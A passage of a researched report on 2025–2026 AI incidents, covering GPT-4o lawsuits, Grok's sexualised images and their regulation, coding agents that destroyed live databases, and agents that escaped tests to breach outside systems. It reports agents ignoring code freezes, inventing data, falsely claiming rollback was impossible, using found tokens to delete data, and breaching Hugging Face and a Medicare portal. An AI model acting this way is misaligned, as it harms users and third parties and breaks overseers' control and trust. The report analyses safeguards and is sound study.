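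The same month, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two allege ChatGPT manipulated users over several months until they became psychotic. The third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that three months of conversations about philosophy led him to see death as freedom, and that on 30 March he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI had retired GPT-4o more than six weeks before that date, so it cannot respond to this claim by saying that the model is gone, as it did with Nelson's and Wan's. If the parents are right, the changes OpenAI made after April 2025 did not remove the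 danger.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covers the families' lawsuits in a San Francisco courtroom. It is still unclear whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others treated it as a friend and described its removal as a loss. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Users campaigned again when the company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

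Withdrawing a faulty system can therefore hurt people who depend on it. The protests are evidence of distress and disruption, but nobody has measured how much lasting harm followed. The warmth and agreeableness that made GPT-4o risky probably also made people attached to it, so those who missed it most may have included some of those it endangered. A company planning such a withdrawal can give long notice, let people try the replacement while the old model still works, and direct those in distress to human help. Withdrawing a version early is also easier. OpenAI rolled back the April update within days, before many people had come to depend on it.

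Keeping the model available may also have caused harm. Wan's parents say she followed GPT-4o's plan for about 25 days in January and February 2026, months after OpenAI had brought the model back. She died the day before OpenAI retired it.

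## Grok's sexualised images in early 2026: a foreseeable failure and the reaction

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the turn of 2026 also owned the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to another person's photo and ask Grok's account to alter it, and the account would post the result as a public reply. Around New Year, users used this feature to make millions of sexualised images, some of them of children. Many of the people in these images had only posted a photo of themselves, whereas the faulty GPT-4o update mainly affected people who had chosen to talk to ChatGPT.

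### How the images spread and what X changed

In May 2025, seven months before the surge in images, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in public on X (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). In December, X opened image generation and editing to all users, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that added a woman's undressed body to a SpaceX rocket. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

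French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. The next day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history, but did not mention the images. X imposed its first restriction on 8 January, or on 9 January according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

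| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Grok's account on X makes images only for paying users | Paying users could carry on, and others could use X's edit button or Grok's separate app and website |
| 14 January | Grok's account no longer puts real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis | The app and website, and on X pictures in leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
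| By 19 March | The app and website make images only for subscribers | Subscribers kept their access |
| By 14 October | The app and website block pornographic content for users in Britain | Users elsewhere |

The payment rule cut the number of images sharply and probably made abusers easier to identify, but Engadget objected that it turned the feature into a premium product. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes a statement in which X described the rule of 14 January as "technological measures". That rule came closer to addressing the problem, but it covered only one of several ways to reach the tool. In February Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International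 Business Times UK, 2026) described an investigation that found such images still on the platform.

X had a much easier fallback than Waymo or Baidu. A robotaxi that stops may block an ambulance, but hardly anyone suffers if a chatbot stops editing photographs for a week. X could have switched the feature off on 2 January and then decided which uses to restore. At the average rate researchers later estimated, each day of delay added about 270,000 sexualised images.

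Changing the software could not undo the harm already done. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in one research sample were still on X, according to Engadget, and files stayed available at their direct URLs after the posts were gone. Nobody can retrieve the copies that viewers saved. For this kind of failure, checking images before they are published is much more useful than rolling back the software afterwards.

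### Estimates of scale

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

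Sampling error could shift the 65% by only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. The estimate for children rests on only 101 cases, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) presents this estimate as a minimum, "at least 23,000" images, although it lies in the middle of that range.

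CCDH's definition of a sexualised image affects its estimate more than sampling error does. CCDH counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, along with more explicit material, and did not look at what users had asked for. Its total therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures that Grok invented from a written description. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many of the estimated three million images were made without consent.

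Other researchers used different counting methods. Conger and colleagues, reporters at the *New York Times*, ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) had an AI model describe 20,000 images and confirmed the proportions on 100 of them. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

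| Count | Period | What it covered | Share of images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 8,300 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | No estimate |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | No estimate | 6,700 |

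The hourly figures differ by less than a factor of two, and the highest one is based on the broadest definition, so the estimated scale is unlikely to be far wrong. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

Bouchaud's data give the best clue about consent. When users called on Grok in a reply, 97.5% of them were replying to somebody else's post. This figure includes people who only asked Grok a question, so it is not a count of victims, but it shows that users rarely asked about their own posts. Bouchaud also found 30 images, 0.15% of the sample, of girls or very young women in minimal clothing, some apparently under five years old. CCDH's figure was 0.5%, perhaps because its category was wider and most of the period it studied came later.

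### Testing whether the failure was foreseeable

Earlier incidents of the same kind are the strongest evidence that a competent analysis could have foreseen a failure, because they don't depend on anyone's prediction. The 404 Media article had already described the same misuse of Grok on X. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had also spread on X, where one post drew 47 million views before it was removed. Microsoft responded by changing its own image tool.

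Reuters reported in January 2026 that campaigners had sent a letter the year before warning that xAI was close to releasing a flood of sexualised images. The letter proves that campaigners saw the danger, but not that anyone with authority over the launch read it. Only internal documents could settle that, and the lawsuits may reveal some. British law was also a warning. Duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, took effect on 17 March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*.

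Blame also depends on whether known safeguards could have reduced the danger without unreasonable effort or expense. Virginia alleges that xAI removed industry-standard protections, which xAI has not conceded. X blocked revealing edits two weeks after the surge began, which suggests that the block did not require long research. American federal courts do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs, but they may accept it as evidence that a precaution was feasible. X could also have let people decide whether strangers may edit their photographs, a safeguard that would not have relied on an AI model to judge what counts as sexual.

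The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". People had been asking Grok to undress women since at least May 2025, so further requests of this kind clearly fit the definition. But the definition has limited force here because the Act uses it mainly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an image editor on a social network is probably not high-risk.

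Other laws reach a similar result by requiring operators to look for risks before launch. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. The European Commission is examining a similar question under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under that Act mentions Grok. One calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread on X as low-risk. Under such laws, an operator can be at fault for not looking for risks, so it gains nothing by arguing that it did not see the danger.

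On this evidence, the misuse was foreseeable. A hazard analysis that included harm to the people in the photographs would have ranked this misuse near the top.

### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who reaches that verdict already knows what happened, and this knowledge distorts judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that one of four outcomes had occurred, usually falsely, and did not tell the others how it ended. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. People tended to rate an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened. The average estimate for a British victory was about a third among people who weren't told the ending and more than half among those told the British had won. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer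 as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Evidence dated before the event is a partial remedy, because the outcome could not have influenced it. But whoever collects it afterwards can still choose the warnings that came true and overlook the rest. Suppose a company receives 200 specific warnings a year about its new features, and ten come true. An investigator who finds one of those ten may call it decisive, but when the manager received it, it had a 5% chance of being right. To judge the manager fairly, the investigator has to know how many similar warnings did not come true.

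A 5% chance of harm can justify action. If the harm would be equivalent to losing $100 million, a safeguard that would prevent it is worth up to $5 million. A precaution should be judged by whether it was worth its cost given what people knew, even if they had no reason to be certain that the harm would occur.

Fischhoff's objection applies less to the earlier incidents than to the letter. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff later found that hindsight bias shrinks when people consider how events could have turned out differently. If Musk had posted nothing on 31 December and the trend had faded, the 404 Media article would still have shown that some users wanted to undress strangers and that Grok would do it. No one appears to have predicted the scale of 4.4 million images in nine days, and claiming that X should have done so would be hindsight. But X did not have to predict it, because it could count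 the images as Grok posted them.

### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. The blocks led to concessions within weeks, but the governments had few ways to check whether the changes would last, and Reuters's tests in February showed that the problem persisted.

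Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but first it must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the case covers the spread of images on X but leaves out xAI, because the law limits what Ofcom can do about images made with a standalone chatbot. In October Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X corrected this, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom is now deciding whether X broke the law.

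The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a separate case on 26 January, which was still undecided in early December. Police searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors in April. Canada has gone further than Britain or the EU: its Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law. California's transport officials took only three weeks to suspend Cruise's permits, partly because Cruise legally needed a permit to operate and X did not.

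In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and 35 state attorneys general jointly called on xAI to stop the images. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March, as did the city of Baltimore. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, according to Anews' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026). Ten thousand proven violations would cost $25 million, but a court would first have to decide whether each image counts as a violation.

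Virginia's central claim in its complaint is that xAI tried to attract users to a lagging product by marketing a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". If a court agrees, it will matter much less whether xAI could have foreseen the harm, because the court will have found that xAI sold the capability that caused it. This is a failure of social alignment in the sense used earlier, because users got what they asked for while other people bore the harm.

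### xAI's defence and free expression

xAI, which SpaceX renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, calls sexual material involving minors "abhorrent" and says that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without consent have any place in Grok. It blames "bad actors", says that it tightened its protections promptly, and wants offenders prosecuted. There is something in this. Some users worked hard to get round Grok's limits, and 404 Media described an online group devoted to it. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first suit against a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was meanwhile facing suits that argue the opposite about responsibility.

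Punishing users does not answer the complaint about the design, because the person who makes a request and the company that builds the tool can both be at fault. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 people, too many to be a handful of determined attackers. "Promptly" also overstates the speed of the first restriction, which came at least eight days after the surge began.

Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. His denial covered only nudity, but an image can sexualise a child without it. Most of the 30 images of girls or very young women that Bouchaud singled out on X showed them in bikinis or transparent clothes. But AI Forensics had also examined 800 items from Grok's website and app and judged that almost 10% showed very young-looking people in sexual activity. *Wired* had published that finding a week before Musk's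 statement.

In a British case brought by Jess Asato, a member of parliament, the company argues that obviously fictitious material cannot breach anyone's privacy, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. This argument would protect much satire, but it fits realistic images badly, because a woman can be harassed over a picture even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

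When the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, raised the possibility of banning X, Musk accused the government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the US Congress, threatened sanctions against Britain if it went ahead. Ofcom responded to the general charge of censorship by saying it does not tell platforms which posts to remove (Advanced Television, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). This is only partly reassuring, because a platform that fears a large fine may remove lawful material even if no official has ordered it to.

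The concern is strongest for measures that also restrict legitimate use. A national block on Grok also stops people who use it for homework, and a ban on X would prevent millions of users who never made an abusive image from posting there. Filters for revealing clothing can also catch fashion pictures and political jokes. Canadian legislators faced this problem when they revised a criminal bill. They extended it to "nearly nude" images but rejected a proposal to cover sexualised or humiliating contexts generally.

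A rule based on consent threatens much less speech. People can mock politicians without a tool that undresses strangers on request. Only about 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures, and a third of those were politicians, so political satire can account for at most about 2% of the sample.

### The reaction beyond Grok

The blocks and the main investigations concerned Grok and X, and other companies' image tools kept operating. Apple and Google had removed smaller "nudifying" apps by other developers from their stores, but Engadget found that they left Grok in place despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other organisations.

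New laws went further. On the day Ofcom opened its case, the British government said a law against creating intimate images without consent would take effect that week, and announced plans to ban apps that undress people in images. The EU's ban on AI tools for making such images took effect on 2 December 2026 and is not limited to Grok. This backlash affected the whole industry, though the ban forbids only one use of image generation. Unlike California's action against Cruise, a general law against a harmful use has to apply to everyone.

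There were good reasons for the response to go beyond Grok. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the forum 4chan, found that 56% of the targets were not celebrities. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh reports posts on the platform inviting users to see a neighbour without clothes, and argues that the problem goes much further than Grok.

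The EU ban will be hardest to enforce against people who run freely available image models on their own computers, where no company can switch off a feature. It should have more effect on large services, which have staff, revenue and a reputation to lose. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new rules as much as enforcement of the old ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce such risks, and the Commission had not reached a decision under that law when the new ban took effect.

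## Coding agents that damaged live systems: limiting and undoing harm

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands, so it can edit files, change a database or publish a new version of a website. A company whose agent deletes its data can often recover all of it, provided someone prepared for such a loss, whereas nobody could retrieve the copies of Grok's images that viewers had saved.

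Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the damage one failure can do before someone stops it. A coding agent's blast radius depends mainly on which systems it can log in to, because it can run many commands before anyone has read the first. The blast radius is larger if the agent breaks into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community and events business for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. He was enthusiastic at first. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he didn't mind running up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days.

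On 18 July Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's system stopped the agent from running commands.

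According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. The app's development and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, so commands the agent ran during development acted on live records.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. News reports quoted this widely, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. The agent also wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. He got his records back, so the main losses were time and trust. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025)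 that he would have challenged the agent's claim about rollback if he had known how unreliable its statements were.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". In his post, quoted by NDTV, he said that Replit had worked through the weekend to start separating development databases from live ones. He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit improved its rollback tools, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, and began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a freeze. On 20 July, the agent had broken another freeze seconds after Lemkin posted that such freezes were unenforceable.

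Replit now bars the agent from modifying live databases and lets it read only a copy. The agent can still restructure the development database, and those changes reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protection against them depends on the user reading the warning. If the agent has renamed a column, for example, publishing deletes the data in that column unless the user confirms the new name.

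### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a version of the service meant for tests. The founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found login details that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Within nine seconds, the command deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's live database.

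PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this and offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. Abdelwahab concedes, however, that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and even on Railway's account the easiest token to create was the most dangerous one.

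Railway already gave customers 48 hours to change their minds when they deleted a volume through its website. But the programming interface that the agent used erased volumes at once. The ordinary backups disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. This is a clear case of societal spread, because the renters had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway and had probably never heard of them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway later recovered all the data, and it also keeps off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay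 to its programming interface, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It also extended the delay to the backups.

### Where each safeguard would have acted

| Safeguard | When it acts | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live environments | Before the agent starts work | Would have kept the agent away from live records | Existed, but the token worked in both |
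| Least privilege | When the agent sends a command | A read-only login would have blocked the deletion | A token for web domains only would have blocked it |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Before the system obeys the command | Lemkin demanded it, but nothing enforced it | The agent's instructions required it, but Railway's interface did not |
| Limits on the rate of change | While the damage is growing | A cap on deleted records could have saved most of them | A cap on commands would have failed, because one was enough |
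| Independent backups | After the damage | The rollback history survived | Only the off-site copies and an old backup survived |
| Tested restoration | Before an accident, so that recovery is quick | Lemkin would have known that rollback worked | Railway could have answered Crane sooner |

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. It is the most dependable preventive measure because it works even if the agent completely misunderstands what it is doing. But someone has to maintain it. When a narrow permission blocks urgent work, the quickest solution is to widen it, and nobody has an equally urgent reason to narrow it again.

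Instructions to the agent are a much weaker safeguard. Cursor's agent had rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it quoted one of those rules after breaking it. Crane concludes that enforcement has to be in the systems that receive the commands, such as Railway's interface and its tokens. That is right, because an agent can't use a permission its token lacks, even if it ignores its instructions.

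A limit on how fast an agent can change data has to count the records affected. If Replit had let its agent delete no more than 1% of the records in an hour, Lemkin would have lost about 12 executives' records in the first hour and would have had that hour to notice the problem. Limiting the number of commands would not have helped, since a single command can empty a whole table.

Delayed deletion is cheap and would have made the PocketOS accident trivial. But 48 hours is too short to cover a weekend. If the agent had deleted something people were less likely to miss that Friday afternoon, the delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before most office staff returned to work. Replit allows seven days to restore a live database after a user removes it, which at least covers a weekend.

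### Recovery point and recovery time

An organisation can plan its backups by setting two targets. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent data, measured in time, that it is prepared to lose. The recovery time objective is the longest it is prepared to be without the service. A hospital may need both to be a few minutes, while a club could lose a week of changes to its membership list without harming anyone.

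Suppose a rental firm takes 60 bookings a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and backs up its database every midnight. An agent deletes the database at 11 p.m.

| Backups | Data lost | Bookings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 23 hours | About 58 |
| Hourly | Less than 1 hour | 2 or 3 at most |
| Continuous history | A few seconds | Probably none |
| Hourly, but the agent deletes them too and the last separate copy is three months old | Three months | About 5,400 |

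More frequent backups reduce the loss only if the agent cannot delete them. The fourth row resembles what PocketOS faced until Railway found its off-site copies. Crane describes the ordinary backups as in the "same blast radius" as the original data. This is a common-cause failure, because one command destroyed both the database and its backup. Backups should therefore be in a separate account, with login details that the agent can't read.

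A continuous history has limits too. Replit lets users return a live database to any second in the past seven days by default. If an agent starts writing wrong prices and nobody notices for ten days, every version in that history contains wrong prices. Restoring an earlier version also removes the good data added since, so a firm that restores Monday's database on Thursday has to first save three days of genuine bookings, then add them back.

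Recovery usually takes longer than copying the data. Suppose staff take 10 minutes to notice a deletion, 30 minutes to find someone authorized to restore the database, and an hour to check the result. Copying 500 gigabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes about 42 minutes. The total is about 2 hours and 20 minutes, and a faster disk would shorten only the copying, which is less than a third of it. Rehearsing the recovery shortens the rest, and staff may also discover that a backup is incomplete. At Replit and PocketOS, much of the delay came from people not knowing whether recovery was possible.

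In July 2026, the Russian security news site SecurityLab reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer's backups restored only part of the data.

### Whether a human approver is enough

A common proposal is to let the agent work freely but make a person approve anything dangerous. This would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Crane had never asked the agent to delete anything, and a request from Railway to confirm the loss of his live database would have been hard to misread.

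Asking users for permission works less well when the requests are frequent. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that users have little practice at refusing. Anthropic had also found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. Watching the work is a reasonable way to catch a bad design, but it is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

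The workload explains much of this. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 would destroy live data. A developer who spends 30 seconds on each request spends 100 minutes a day approving them. If the developer catches nine out of ten dangerous requests, one gets through every 50 working days. At a company with 100 such developers, two would get through every day. If the company required approval only for irreversible actions, and each developer had two of those a day, the developer could spend five minutes on each and still save an hour and a half.

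An approver also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Amazon's retail website and app failed for some customers in March 2026, and more than 22,000 people reported problems (Fortune, 2026). Amazon says that one of several outages it reviewed that month involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. That outage happened even though a person made the decision. Lemkin was in a similar position when the agent told him that his data was gone. A useful approval screen would show facts that the platform has checked, such as the name of the database, the number of live records in it and the age of the last separate backup.

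Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, for example by text message or email. These would stop an agent from approving its own request, but they would not protect against a tired engineer who approves everything, or one who has written so little code lately that the danger is no longer obvious. Approval works best when reserved for a few serious actions, with permissions and backups to limit or undo the damage if the person makes a mistake.

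### AI failures or ordinary operations failures

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about what caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's report that engineers had let AWS's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without oversight, and that Kiro caused the outage by choosing to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

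Amazon's argument has some merit. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. Conventional software also causes such failures, including a far more serious one than Kiro's in October 2025, when a bug in automation software took down AWS services for 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo. Replit's shared database and Railway's unrestricted token were also bad practice by standards that long predate coding agents.

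But the access settings explain only why the agent could delete the environment, not why it tried to. flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a hostile blog post, argues that Amazon's rebuttal confirms the core of the story while playing it down. Abdelwahab, whose company had its own reasons to blame the agent, more usefully compares the agent with automated scripts, which had used Railway's interface for years under the same rules. Someone who writes a script knows what it is for, whereas an agent works from its interpretation of the task, which can drift. A script written to manage web domains would not have searched the computer for a token and deleted a volume.

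With narrower permissions the agents could not have deleted the data, and with better judgement they would not have tried. If an investigator blames the AI, the company waits for a better model, rewrites the instructions or bans the tool, whereas if the investigator blames operations, the company fixes permissions and backups. Companies should fix permissions and backups first, even if they think the agent was mostly to blame, because they can do so within days and the changes also protect against careless staff and hackers.

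The label also affects what a company learns. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that an internal Amazon document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. The deletion may have corrected an error, since Amazon maintains that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, but if the phrase was accurate, engineers lost a chance to see a pattern. Amazon had a commercial interest in how the incidents were labelled, because it sells Kiro and, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports, had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools every week. Outside classification is not much help yet. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) counts the outages as an AI incident and attributes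 them to poor review of AI-generated code, but the entry was itself machine-generated.

After the December outage, Amazon began requiring a second engineer to review access to live systems. That precaution makes sense on either reading, but the purely operational reading leaves out that an agent changes how likely an old weakness is to cause harm. A token forgotten in a file is a small risk when only a few trusted colleagues use the computer, and a much larger one when an agent searches every file for a way to finish its task. A hazard analysis written before a company adopted agents will have rated that token by how people behave, so the company has to redo it assuming that an agent will sooner or later use every permission it can find.

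## AI agents that entered outside systems, and the duty to report

If an AI agent enters another organisation's system and only reads files, the owner may never find out, whereas people soon notice when an agent deletes their own company's database because they cannot work. During 2026, agents under test or in training at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta left their test environments and reached real organisations' systems. The response depended on who noticed and how long they took to tell the others involved.

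Two OpenAI cases have the fullest public timelines. One concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other concerns a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's national health insurance system, Medicare.

| Case (all dates 2026) | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
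| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | – | – | By late September |

The dates for the last two cases are less complete. Anthropic's come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's come from bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article that describes Google's case as the first known of its kind. Anthropic's tests went back to April, however, so Google's case may not have happened first. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

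So many similar failures in a few months could have a common cause, such as an outside contractor that set up tests for several companies. A contractor cannot explain the two OpenAI cases, which came from the company's internal training and evaluation. Anthropic's breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations. If one contractor configured tests for several of the other companies, a single mistake could have affected them all and a single correction would have protected them, but if the mistakes were separate, each company has to find and correct its own.

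### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a connection between several alerts revealed the attack. Hugging Face then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Because the intrusion had spread over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day.

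Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack records with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the records because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. It advises others to choose and vet such a fallback before they need it. A hospital or a government agency, without Hugging Face's experience in hosting models, would struggle to set one up during an attack.

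OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, six days after the main attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. The next day, OpenAI staff traced the attack to the company's own agents. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

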